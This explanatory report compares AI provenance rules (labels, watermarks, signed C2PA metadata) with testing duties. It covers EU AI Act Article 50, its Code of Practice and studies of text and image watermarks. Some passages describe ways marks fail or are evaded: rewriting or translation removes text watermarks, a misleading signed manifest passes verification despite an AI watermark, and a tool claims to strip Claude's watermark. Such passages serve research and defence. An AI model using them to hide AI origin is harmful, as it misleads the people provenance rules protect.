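# Regulating Where AI Output Comes From and Regulating Whether It Is Correct and Safe

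## What provenance rules and assurance rules each establish

Governments regulate the output of artificial intelligence (AI) with two kinds of rule. A provenance rule requires someone to mark, record or disclose the origin of content. For example, a company may have to embed a machine-readable signal in every picture its image generator makes. An assurance rule requires evidence that an AI system or its output is accurate, reliable or safe, such as test results for a program that ranks job applicants. The European Union, China and some US states have provenance rules in force, and the EU has also passed assurance rules.

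Knowing where a text came from seldom settles whether it is correct. Yet provenance rules and assurance rules may compete for the same officials' time and the same compliance budgets. This raises the question of crowding out, or whether governments and companies test AI less than they would have if they had never adopted watermarks and labels.

### A genuine photograph and a machine-checked proof

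Suppose a photographer takes a picture of people queuing outside a bank that is giving away concert tickets. The camera attaches a signed record of the time and the device, and nobody alters the file. That afternoon someone posts the picture with the caption "Run on the bank". Software that reads the record will correctly confirm the signature, because a real camera took the picture that day, even though the caption is false.

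The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry-led group, maintains an open standard for recording a file's origin and history. It concedes in its explainer that such a record does not by itself show that what the file depicts is "true, accurate or factual". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) goes further in *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), saying that a picture that passes every technical check can still gain undeserved trust when someone takes it out of context.

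The gap between origin and correctness is wider still in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof came without a paper, as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

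One day later the volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds:

- The formal statement of the hypothesis is the right one. It was already part of Mathlib, where experts had vetted it.
- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people reported.
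- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the code is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several proof checkers, in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

None of the four tests concerns who or what wrote the code, so they would have been the same for a proof by a professor or an unknown student.

A second proof came out on the day of Alpöge's release. The Stanford mathematician Vakil (2026), in *Hurried Announcement*, posted a draft by Alessandro Masullo that was "all human, with no AI". An expert had been reading the 940-page draft for months. About eight hours later, Torres reports, Vakil added that several people had found problems in it with the help of AI models. A reader who preferred the human work because of its authorship would have chosen the draft with the reported problems. One pair of proofs cannot show that AI is better at mathematics in general,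 but in this case the author's identity contributed little once a direct check was available.

A Lean check is also limited, because it does not establish that the code states the intended theorem. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a short Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. The statement is false, because Lean counts zero among the natural numbers and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It still compiles, so a person has to notice the error. Buzzard also looked at 290 theorems that OpenAI had published with Lean code in October 2026. In around 38 cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only the words "comes with Lean code" could easily have thought so.

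The mathematician Benjamin Friedman raises a more basic objection in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He accepts results that Lean has verified but calls doing so "basically an appeal to authority", because the believer has not studied the argument. The objection is fair for people who take the verdict on someone else's word, but it is weaker when outsiders can repeat the check. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, published the scripts for a full run at the University of Waterloo, and Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, posted the results of another at MIT. Both used Anthropic's own coding agent to manage the work, which might look like a conflict of interest, but the verdicts came from ordinary checking programs, some of them written by people who had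 no part in the proof.

Knowing where output came from still helps in deciding how closely to check it, but has no bearing on whether it then passes. On Xena, Buzzard advises running extra tests before relying on Lean code that an AI wrote, and opening such code only in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, in case it does damage.

### Marks and records of origin

*Provenance* is the record of where a piece of content came from, what made it and how it has changed since. Provenance rules rely on three devices to convey it.

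A *label* is a notice that people can see or hear, such as the words "AI-generated" under a video. A *watermark* is a signal within the content itself, for example in an image's pixels or a text's word choices, that a detector can use to tell that AI made the content. *Signed metadata* is information describing a file, sent with it and cryptographically signed so that later changes to either the file or the description can be detected. C2PA is a standard for this kind of metadata.

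Metadata and watermarks can both fail. Social media sites often strip metadata when a user uploads a file, and *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), which describes Google's system for marking images, gives this as one reason for using watermarks. Watermarks can also be removed or forged. NIST compares a valid signature to a notary's stamp, because it establishes that the signer vouched for the metadata, which may still be wrong. For example, Katz (2026) points out in *AI Content Must Now Carry a Label. Cameras Are Next* that a signing camera pointed at a deepfake on a screen will truthfully record that it took the picture. Katz works for a company that sells provenance tools, which makes this admission somewhat more credible.

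### Tests, checks and paperwork

Assurance rules vary more than provenance rules do. A *system test* measures how an AI system performs over many inputs, before or during its use. For example, a hospital might ask a medical chatbot 5,000 questions with known answers and count the mistakes. An *output check* examines one particular output, as when a court clerk looks up a case that a lawyer has cited or a computer checks a proof in Lean. A *documentation duty* requires a company to hand over documents about its testing, but doesn't require the recipient to repeat or check the tests. As with signed metadata, the recipient learns what the company vouches for but has to trust that it is true.

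Most assurance rules require tests of a system, or documentation of them, rather than checks of each output, partly because checking an output can take much more computing than watermarking it. By October 2025 Google had watermarked more than ten billion images and video frames, and Gowal and colleagues aimed to add less than a tenth to the time it takes to generate an image. Buzzard describes on Xena what it took to check another machine-written proof, Anthropic's 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem. His own computer ran out of memory, and the code compiled only on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Most outputs, such as a summary of a lease, also lack anything as definite as a theorem to check against, so a proof checker can't verify them.

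A system test measures average performance. If a chatbot answers 95% of the test questions correctly, its next user knows the odds of getting a correct answer but cannot tell whether a particular answer is correct.

### A label and a checker compared

A hypothetical example shows how much a label can add to an estimate of error. Suppose AI wrote 600 of 1,000 answers to factual questions and got 10% (60) wrong, while people wrote the other 400 and got 8% (32) wrong. In total, 92 answers are wrong, so a reader who knows nothing else about an answer should estimate a 9.2% chance that it is wrong, or 10% if it carries an accurate AI label.

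If every answer has an accurate label of its origin, the estimate rises to 10% for an answer labeled "AI" and falls to 8% for one labeled "human".

In the next case, a checker replaces the labels. It catches 80% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 5% of correct ones, so it flags about 74 of the 92 wrong answers and about 45 of the 908 correct ones, 119 in all. Roughly 62% of the flagged answers are wrong. Of the 881 answers it passes, about 18, or 2.1%, are wrong.

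| What the reader knows about an answer | Chance that it is wrong |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.2% |
| AI wrote it | 10% |
| A person wrote it | 8% |
| The checker flagged it | about 62% |
| The checker passed it | about 2% |
| AI wrote it and the checker flagged it | 64% |
| A person wrote it and the checker flagged it | about 58% |

A flag is much stronger evidence of an error than an AI label is. A wrong answer is 16 times as likely as a correct one to be flagged (80% against 5%), but only 1.1 times as likely to have come from AI (65% against 59%). Knowing that AI wrote an answer therefore barely changes the estimated chance that it is wrong. The last two rows assume that the checker works equally well whether or not AI wrote the answer. On that assumption, the label still adds a little information after a flag.

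An AI label would be a useful warning if AI made errors much more often than people did. Suppose AI gave 60% of the answers and got 30% of them wrong, while people got 2% of theirs wrong. The overall error rate would be 18.8%, and the label would change a reader's estimate of the chance that an answer was wrong to either 30% or 2%. But the reader would need to know both error rates, which the label doesn't give and somebody has to run a system test to find.

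An inaccurate check also provides little information. With the original error rates, a check that caught 30% of wrong answers and wrongly flagged 25% of correct ones would raise the estimated probability that a flagged answer is wrong to about 11%, making it barely more informative than the label.

### When origin is the property that matters

A photograph that purports to show an event is the opposite case, because people rely on photographs as traces of events. An image generator could, by luck, draw a flooded railway station with the water at exactly the right height, but the picture would still be no evidence of a flood, because nothing that happened at the station helped produce it. If 300 of 1,000 such pictures come from generators, an unlabeled picture has a 30% chance of being fabricated. With a perfect label, a viewer would know whether it was, which no measurement of the generator's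 accuracy could establish.

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in 2023, a fabricated audio clip spread in which a leading candidate and a journalist seemed to discuss rigging the vote. Katz argues that provenance metadata might have reduced the harm, which is plausible because the clip mattered only as a record of a conversation. Katz says the same of the sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift that drew over 45 million views in 2024, but this is harder to accept because such pictures harm their subject even if every viewer knows they are fake.

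Knowing where content came from is rarely enough to establish that it is accurate, even for photographs. The picture of the bank queue was real, but that did not show that its caption was true. Still, viewers who cannot tell whether a picture is a photograph or a fabrication have no reason to start checking its caption.

### Four routes to crowding out

Crowding out means that there is less of one measure because of another. The order of events does not establish this, since a government may pass a labelling law one year and postpone its testing rules the next for unrelated reasons. Someone who alleges crowding out has to say what would have happened without the labelling law and how the law made the difference. Four routes are plausible, and each would leave different evidence.

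Regulators have limited time and money, so an agency with a dozen engineers may assign them to write watermarking guidance and delay its work on test methods. Budgets and staffing records could provide evidence of this if they showed people moving from testing work to labelling work. Finishing a labelling code on time and a testing standard late would prove little, because the standard may be harder to write. Internal papers in which staff attribute the delay to the labelling work would be far better evidence, as would a comparison with a similar agency that had no labelling work.

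Provenance rules could also crowd out safety testing through companies' compliance budgets, because a firm that has to build watermarks and detectors may pay for them by cutting its testing. Total compliance spending would not show whether this happened, since a firm may well spend more on both. California's law applies to generative AI providers with more than a million monthly users, as Katz notes. Researchers could compare firms just above and just below that threshold if the firms disclosed their testing budgets. If only the firms above it cut their testing after the law took effect, the case for crowding out would be strong.

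Labelling laws may also weaken political support for stronger rules. Legislators who have passed one may feel that they have dealt with AI, and companies may offer labels as a cheap alternative to compulsory testing. Strong evidence of this would be a bill that lost its testing duties in the same negotiation that added labels, or opponents of a testing bill who argued that the labelling law was enough. Counting laws state by state is less reliable, because states that are keen to regulate AI will tend to pass both kinds, which could hide a real effect.

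Lastly, readers may check less for themselves. Someone who sees a badge of authenticity may skip the search that would have shown the caption to be false, and someone used to AI labels may assume that an unlabelled text is reliable human work. NIST warns that transparency can create "a false sense of trust". C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether to distrust media without its credentials, so readers still have to judge such media themselves. Researchers can test whether labels reduce checking by showing them to a randomly chosen group and not to others, then counting how many people in each group look a claim up. A change in reported trust would be weaker evidence, because people can trust an item more and still check it.

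Provenance rules could also help assurance. Katz describes provenance as an evidentiary layer on which other protections can build. Labels might, for example, help scarce checkers find the answers that most need checking. With the first set of error rates above, the gain would be slight, because 100 AI answers contain 10 errors on average and 100 answers drawn at random contain about 9. With the second set, the averages would be 30 and 19. Evidence of a loss on one of the four routes therefore has to be weighed against any such gain.

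### Yardsticks for comparing the rules

Five yardsticks make it possible to compare rules as different as a European regulation and a US purchasing memo.

A rule may bind private companies, bind only government agencies, or be voluntary. Its start date often differs from its adoption date, and a single law may have several start dates. According to Katz, California's AI Transparency Act has applied to AI providers since 2 August 2026 and will apply to large online platforms from 1 January 2027 and to makers of cameras and phones from 1 January 2028.

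The maximum fine for breaching the EU's transparency duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. California's penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation, so the two headline figures are not directly comparable.

Who does the checking matters as much as the size of the fine. It may be the company itself, an outside body, a public authority or nobody. Katz observes that in the C2PA system, large firms that build the signing tools also set the conformance rules and decide which signers to trust. By contrast, people with no stake in the result were free to test the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis.

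The last measure is how much a government spends on carrying out a rule and how many people it employs to do so. These figures are the most directly relevant to the first route to crowding out. They can also be the hardest to obtain, because an agency with a single AI office may not record how much staff time went to labels and how much to tests.

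## The EU duty to mark and label AI-generated content

The EU's provenance rules are in Article 50 of the AI Act, its general regulation on artificial intelligence. They have applied since 2 August 2026 and bind two groups. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. A *deployer* uses an AI system professionally. A company that sells an image generator is a provider, and an advertising agency that makes posters with it is a deployer. Someone who makes a deepfake for private amusement is neither, but a person who regularly earns money from deepfakes is a deployer, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

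### What Article 50 requires

The first four paragraphs of *Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* (ai-act-law.eu) each create a duty.

| Paragraph | Who has the duty | What they must do | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Providers of systems that interact directly with people, such as chatbots | Design the system so that people learn they are dealing with AI | Cases where this is obvious to a reasonably observant person; authorised police systems, unless the public uses them to report crimes |
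| 2 | Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text | Mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated or manipulated | Help with standard editing; changes that do not substantially alter the input; authorised police use |
| 3 | Deployers of systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric traits | Tell the people exposed to the system that it is operating | Lawful use to detect, prevent or investigate crime |
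| 4 | Deployers who make deepfakes, or who publish AI text to inform the public on matters of public interest | Disclose that AI generated or manipulated the content | Authorised police use; for text, human review or editorial control combined with editorial responsibility. Evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works need only a discreet disclosure |

Paragraph 5 adds that people must get this information clearly, and no later than their first contact with the system or the content. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a notice in the terms and conditions, or only in a film's end credits, would not meet this requirement. Paragraph 6 keeps the Act's separate duties for high-risk systems in force, so the provider of a program that ranks job applicants must still carry out the required tests even if it adds a label. Paragraph 7 requires the AI Office, the Commission's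 department for AI, to encourage codes of practice. If the Commission finds a code inadequate, it can impose common rules instead. The maximum fine for breaking the transparency duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

Paragraphs 1 and 3 concern contact with a system, and paragraphs 2 and 4 concern the origin of content. Paragraph 2 requires marking techniques to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain these words. They came out on 20 July, thirteen days before the duty began, and do not bind the courts. In Orrick's summary, an effective technique lets a detector find the mark and lets people use the result to identify AI content. A reliable technique accurately distinguishes AI content from other content, and a robust one still does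 so under varying conditions, for example after someone compresses the file. Interoperable techniques work together across companies and systems.

Providers must achieve all four qualities only "as far as this is technically feasible", and they may take costs and the state of the art into account. The article sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false-alarm rate, so someone other than the legislators has to decide how reliable the marking must be.

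The guidelines also exclude source code, very short outputs and data that only machines will read from the marking duty. The law firms Reed Smith (2026) and Stephenson Harwood list AI translations as excluded too, but Orrick lists them among the changes that still require a mark. A company can also leave output unmarked if it keeps the output in-house, runs the system in a controlled environment and guards against foreseeable misuse.

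Deployers are responsible for the label that people can see. The Act defines a *deepfake* as an AI-made or AI-altered image, recording or video that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Reed Smith reports that this definition is broad under the guidelines. A photorealistic portrait of an invented person can qualify, because such a person could plausibly exist. An advertisement can also qualify if AI makes the product look better than it is, but not if AI only creates the background behind the product. The provider's invisible watermark cannot replace the label, because viewers must be able to notice the disclosure without any tool.

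Most AI-written text needs no visible label, because the duty covers only text published to inform the public on matters such as health, politics or consumer safety. Even then, a publisher may omit the label if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission describes human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by people who know the subject. Editorial control includes fact-checking, and running a spell-checker is not enough for either.

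Under this exception, a newspaper has to label an AI-written article on hospital waiting times only if an editor hasn't checked it. If readers trust labelled articles less, publishers have a reason to check more. The labelling duty would then encourage checks rather than crowd them out, provided that editors really carry them out.

### The Code of Practice

Article 50 does not specify a marking technique, so providers could not tell from the law alone what to build. The AI Office therefore organised a voluntary Code of Practice. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, six independent experts drafted it in three rounds of consultation, starting in September 2025, with more than 187 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments. The Commission published the final version, which contains four commitments for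 providers and four for deployers, on 10 June 2026.

Providers who sign promise to mark images, audio, video and text in files such as PDFs with both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. A chatbot's reply has no file to carry metadata, so a watermark is enough, and replies under 200 tokens don't need one. (A *token* is a word or part of a word, and 200 tokens make roughly 150 English words.) IPTC (2026), the news industry's body for metadata standards, reports that signatories also promise to preserve existing metadata marks in material their systems transform and to forbid users from removing them.

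Signatories also commit to offering a detector, normally free of charge. Because detection is less reliable for chatbot text, companies may for now limit access to detectors for such text to verified experts, such as researchers and fact-checkers. Signatories also commit to pursuing the Act's four qualities and documenting their compliance. By 2 February 2027, they must make their watermark detectors interoperable, for example by running a shared detector or embedding readable information that identifies the right one. IPTC notes that until then, a fact-checker with a picture of unknown origin has to try each company's detector in turn.

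Deployers promise to label deepfakes and public-interest text, train their staff and correct missing labels. The other two commitments cover artistic works and human review. The Code provides free icons, and in user tests in several member states, icons with a word such as "modified" were clearer than icons without one.

The law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) describes several changes made during the drafting of the Code. The first draft, from December 2025, called for several layers of marking without specifying them. It also required companies to log or fingerprint their output "where necessary", but both measures are now optional. The second draft, from March 2026, made a publicly readable watermark compulsory for images, audio and video, but the final Code treats it as one of four ways to make detectors interoperable. The drafters also dropped a taxonomy that would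 have required deployers to classify content as "fully AI-generated" or "AI-assisted".

One of the cuts affects the exception for human review. The first draft would have required publishers using the exception to log the reviewer's name and the date of approval, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*. The final Code requires them to name a person with editorial responsibility and describe their procedures, but not to record individual reviews. This spares newsrooms some paperwork, but it leaves inspectors with little evidence of whether anyone checked a particular article, which weakens the incentive to check.

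On 8 and 9 July 2026 the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found the Code adequate for demonstrating compliance. Reed Smith points out that following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance. Authorities will focus on whether signatories keep to the Code, and may count doing so in their favour when setting a fine. Companies that do not sign must show by other means that their marks are good enough.

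About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July and 266 by 18 November, according to the European Commission (2026). Of these, 103 signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 signed both. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI all signed as providers. Amazon and the image generator Midjourney are not on the list, but Article 50 also binds non-signatories. The figure of 103 somewhat overstates how many companies with generators have signed, because firms that only sell marking or detection tools can also sign the provider section.

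### How signed metadata works

The Code does not name a metadata standard, but IPTC considers C2PA the only technology that meets its description. A program that attaches a C2PA record to a picture goes through four steps:

1. It writes a *manifest*, a block of statements about the file. One statement might be that a certain image generator created the picture.
2. It runs the file's bytes through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single byte produces a completely different string. The program puts this *hash* into the manifest, which ties the manifest to that exact file.
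3. It signs the manifest with a private key that only the signer holds. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that nobody has altered the manifest since.
4. It adds a certificate, in which an authority vouches that the key belongs to the signer. A second authority may vouch for the first, and so on up to a root authority. This is the *certificate chain*.

Software that verifies the picture checks that the certificate chain ends at an authority on its trusted list, checks the signature, and recomputes the hash to compare it with the one in the manifest. If all three checks pass, the viewer knows who signed the manifest and that the file is unchanged.

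The hash makes the record fragile. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) lists resizing, re-encoding, screenshots and upload to a platform among the ordinary events that strip or invalidate a manifest. Once the manifest is gone, verification software finds no credentials, just as it finds none for a photo that never had any.

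C2PA uses *soft bindings* to find a lost manifest from the content itself. One kind is a watermark that carries an identifier in the pixels or the sound. The other is a *fingerprint*, a short code that software computes from what the picture looks like, so that similar pictures get similar codes. Software can use either one to find a copy of the manifest in an online repository, if the signer stored one there.

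### How a text watermark works

A chatbot's reply is only a string of characters, so its watermark has to lie in the choice of words. A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes the simplest kind of watermark, in which a secret key splits the vocabulary at each step into a "green" list and a "red" list. The program then slightly raises the scores of all green tokens before the draw.

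Suppose the model has written "The weather was" and assigns "lovely" and "pleasant" about equal probabilities. If "pleasant" is green, the model will choose it somewhat more often than it otherwise would. The key produces a new split for the next word. Readers notice nothing, but a detector with the key can reconstruct every split and count the green tokens.

The detector compares its count with what chance would produce. If a text has *T* tokens, of which *G* are green, and the green list contains a share *γ* of the vocabulary, then

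*z* = (*G* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*)).

The top of the fraction is the surplus of green tokens, and the bottom is the standard deviation, the typical size of random variation. Suppose half the vocabulary is green and a text of 200 tokens contains 130 green ones. An unmarked text of that length would contain 100 on average, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. The surplus of 30 therefore gives a *z* of about 4.2. About one in 75,000 unmarked texts of that length would contain 130 or more green tokens.

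A detector with this threshold would still wrongly flag about 130 of every ten million human-written texts. When OpenAI explained in 2024 why it had not released a text watermark it had built, false alarms at scale were one of its concerns.

Short texts are harder to judge. If 26 of 40 tokens are green, the share is the same 65%, but *z* is only 1.9, and about one in 25 unmarked texts of that length would score at least as high. Predictable text is also harder to judge, because the model has few sensible continuations to choose from. After "The capital of France is", it has practically one, and a small bonus for green tokens will not change its choice.

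SynthID-Text, the watermark that Google has used in its Gemini chatbot since 2024, draws several candidate tokens at each step from the model's ordinary probabilities, without raising any scores. The key and the preceding tokens determine a pseudorandom number for each candidate, called the *g-value*, and the candidates go through a knockout tournament in which the higher g-value wins. If the candidates are "big" and "large", "big" may have the higher g-value in one sentence and "large" in the next. The detector averages the g-values of all the tokens in a text, and this average tends to be higher in watermarked text.

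In its "non-distortionary" setting, the method leaves the probability of any single response unchanged, so it should not reduce quality. A small drawback is that answers to the same question become more alike if the key stays the same. A stronger setting makes detection easier but distorts these probabilities.

### Tests of text watermarks

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that every Claude model released after 2 August would watermark all its text with a method based on SynthID-Text, and that users could not turn it off. Some users cancelled their subscriptions. A tool that claimed to remove the watermark gathered more than ten thousand stars on GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. The most common complaint was that the watermark would spoil code. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reported that experts rejected the idea that watermarking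 makes AI writing worse, but nobody outside Anthropic could compare Claude's output with and without the mark.

Nemecek and colleagues therefore tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open models, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, in the non-distortionary setting. They gave each model 500 open-ended questions and generated three answers to each: one with the watermark and two without it, the first from the same random seed as the watermarked answer and the second from a different seed. The third answer was a control for how much two unwatermarked answers differ by chance. They did the same for 364 programming problems, with ten attempts at each, and fixed in advance how large a difference would count as a loss of quality.

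| Result | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in perplexity of prose with the watermark | −0.3% | −0.3% |
| Programs that passed their tests, with the watermark | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Programs that passed their tests, without it | 61.4% | 63.8% |
| Watermarked prose that the detector caught at 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
| Watermarked prose that the detector caught at 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |
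| Separation score for prose | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Separation score for code | 0.55 | 0.57 |

Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts a text, and a rise can indicate worse writing. The watermark barely changed it, and on Llama, changing the random seed shifted it five times as much, by 1.5%. An AI judge that was not told which answers had the watermark rated most pairs as ties. Overall, the watermarked answers had a win rate of 50.1% on Gemma and 51.5% on Llama, where 50% would mean no preference.

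The results for code were more mixed. The watermark made no measurable difference to Gemma's correctness but lowered Llama's by 3.1 percentage points, more than chance would easily explain. The users' complaint therefore had some basis, though the loss was small and appeared in only one of the two models.

Detection worked less well, especially for code. The separation score, which is the probability that a watermarked text scores higher than an unmarked one, was close to 0.5 for code, or little better than a coin toss. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical with and without the watermark because the model had so little freedom in what it wrote. Most were also short. Nemecek and colleagues conclude that Article 50's detectability duty may go unmet for code, but the Commission has placed source code outside the marking duty, so this failure matters less in law than they suggest.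 The same problem could still affect other predictable text, such as short factual answers and filled-in forms.

The Code requires a watermark on chatbot text of 200 tokens or more, but at exactly 200 tokens the detector missed 61% of watermarked prose passages. This was with a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked text, a much laxer standard than the *z* of 4.2 above. Suppose 300 of 1,000 such passages come from the watermarked model. The detector will flag 117 of these and 7 of the others, so a flag is strong evidence, since about 94% of flagged passages come from the model. But the 183 passages it misses make up 21% of the 876 unflagged ones, so the absence of a flag lowers the probability that a passage came from the model only from 30% to 21%.

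A company's own detector may do better than the one Nemecek and colleagues used, which took a simple average of the g-values. Google also distributes a trained detector, and Anthropic may run a stronger setting than the one Nemecek and colleagues tested. Earlier research they review suggests that light editing leaves most of the mark in place, while translation or a thorough rewrite by another model removes most or all of it.

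Outsiders cannot answer such questions about the deployed systems. They do not know how strong Claude's watermark is, whether it switches off for predictable text, or how Anthropic will calibrate its planned public detector. They also cannot check Anthropic's assurance that the watermark identifies no user. The published method embeds no personal information in the text, but a company that gave each customer a different key could trace a text by checking which key matches, and no test of the text alone would reveal this.

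Outsiders could test one of Anthropic's assurances, that the watermark adds no hidden characters or extra tokens. Testing supported it, which counts modestly in Anthropic's favour. Nemecek and colleagues want vendors to release matched outputs with and without the watermark and to disclose their settings, which would take little effort. Auditing the keys would require an accredited independent body, and none exists yet.

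### When metadata and watermark disagree

The Code's two layers are meant to back each other up, but each is checked independently. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, showed that an image can pass both checks even when its manifest and watermark contradict each other. They generated 500 images with the model Stable Diffusion XL, embedded a 256-bit watermark in each using Meta's Pixel Seal, and signed the images with one of two C2PA manifests. The accurate manifest declared that an AI model had created the picture, while the misleading one recorded only an edit in a photo editor and omitted the field for AI origin, as the C2PA specification allows.

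All 500 images with the misleading manifest had a valid signature and still carried the AI watermark. The team submitted one to the public Content Credentials Verify website, which displayed it as edited by a human and did not mention AI. The site did warn that it did not recognise the certificate's issuer, because the researchers had made their own certificate. A forger who used a mainstream photo editor with a trusted certificate would not trigger that warning.

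The contradiction remained when the team compressed the watermarked images, cropped them or put them through a simulated screenshot before signing. In every case, the detector read at least 90% of the watermark's bits correctly, compared with about 50% in unmarked images. A simple program that compared the two layers sorted all 3,500 test images correctly, including 2,000 with contradictory signals.

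The perfect score partly reflects the set-up. The researchers used a single, very robust watermark and controlled both the marking and the checking. With a weaker watermark, editing could erase the signal, leaving nothing to contradict the false manifest. Still, the fix is easy to implement, and the Code does not fully provide for it. Signatories promise to retain existing metadata when their AI systems transform a picture, but the maker of a conventional photo editor, which is not a generator, need not check for a watermark before signing a manifest.

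### Recovering a lost record

Soft bindings are supposed to help when a platform has stripped the manifest. In their October 2026 benchmark, Kazempourradi and colleagues used openly available tools to test 12 watermarking methods in 39 configurations for images, audio and video, and 35 fingerprinting methods. They measured how often each method survived routine changes to a file and how often it raised a false alarm.

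False alarms were a serious problem for TrustMark, a well-known watermark. The standard detector of every version reported a mark on between 5.9% and 15.3% of images that had none. The benchmark paper recommends testing for the identifier that the verifier expects, which avoids most such errors but requires knowing that identifier in advance.

A fingerprint search can return the wrong file, and the risk grows with the size of the registry. The team therefore set a strict limit of one false match in ten million comparisons. At this limit, the best method recognised 75.5% of altered images, and the best one whose licence clearly permits commercial use recognised 65.0%. Even at this limit, about one search in ten through a registry of a million files would produce a false match, because each search makes a million comparisons.

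Using both kinds of soft binding helped because they often failed on different files, but together they linked only 69% of the attacked image copies to their records. Embedding a watermark could also interfere with fingerprinting. It changed the fingerprints of 62% of images so much that one standard method, ISCC, no longer matched them with the originals. The same file could also yield different watermark bits on different types of processor, because the computers converted colours slightly differently.

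Only system tests of the marks revealed these problems. Article 50 requires reliability, but a company's statement that it uses watermarks doesn't show whether its detector misses one text in a hundred or six in ten. The Code tells signatories to assess detection accuracy and how it varies with the length and type of content. But no common benchmarks exist yet, and Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, expects providers to rely at first on their own tests. Without outside measurement, a provider could appear to comply while using a mark that hardly works.

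A provenance rule therefore needs its own testing, which complicates the question of whether such rules crowd out work on correctness and safety. Testing a watermark properly takes statisticians, engineers and computing time that a regulator or company could otherwise use to test whether a model's answers are correct. A government that tests provenance thoroughly may thus strain its testing staff more than one that checks compliance only superficially. But the skills carry over, and a team that has learned to measure false alarms in watermark detection can apply the same methods to a medical chatbot.

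### Providers on 2 December 2026

The marking duty applied immediately to systems that came onto the market from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave providers of older systems until 2 December to comply. Jarovsky (2026) noted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that these providers became liable on that day to the same fines as providers of newer systems.

Google had been watermarking text for two years, and images for longer, when it signed the Code in July. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners in Google's SynthID work. Anthropic's August announcement covered only models released after 2 August, so any older Claude models still on the market needed a mark by December. OpenAI withheld its text watermark in 2024, but by signing the Code it committed to watermarking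 chatbot text of more than 200 tokens.

Smaller providers were probably further from complying. An audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues, conducted before the duty began and cited in Nemecek and colleagues' image study, found adequate watermarking in only 38% of the AI image generators it covered and C2PA-style labelling in 18%. The list of signatories grew during the autumn, but it lists commitments and doesn't show how many systems were marking their output on 2 December.

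National market surveillance authorities are mainly responsible for enforcement. The AI Office is responsible when the same company provides both the system and the general-purpose model behind it, as with Claude or Gemini, or when the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. By 5 December the duty had applied to older systems for three days, too short for an investigation to lead to a fine. An authority that investigates will first need a way to check whether a mark works, and the deadline for interoperable detectors is still two months away.

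The EU has decided that marking is not enough for intimate deepfakes. Since 2 December it has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, as well as systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than double the maximum for a missing watermark.

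## The EU duties on accuracy, robustness and safety, and their delay

Under the AI Act's assurance rules, providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, test their systems and declare how accurate they are. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, must evaluate them for large-scale dangers. In July 2026, days before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin, the EU postponed them by 16 months, but it did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models.

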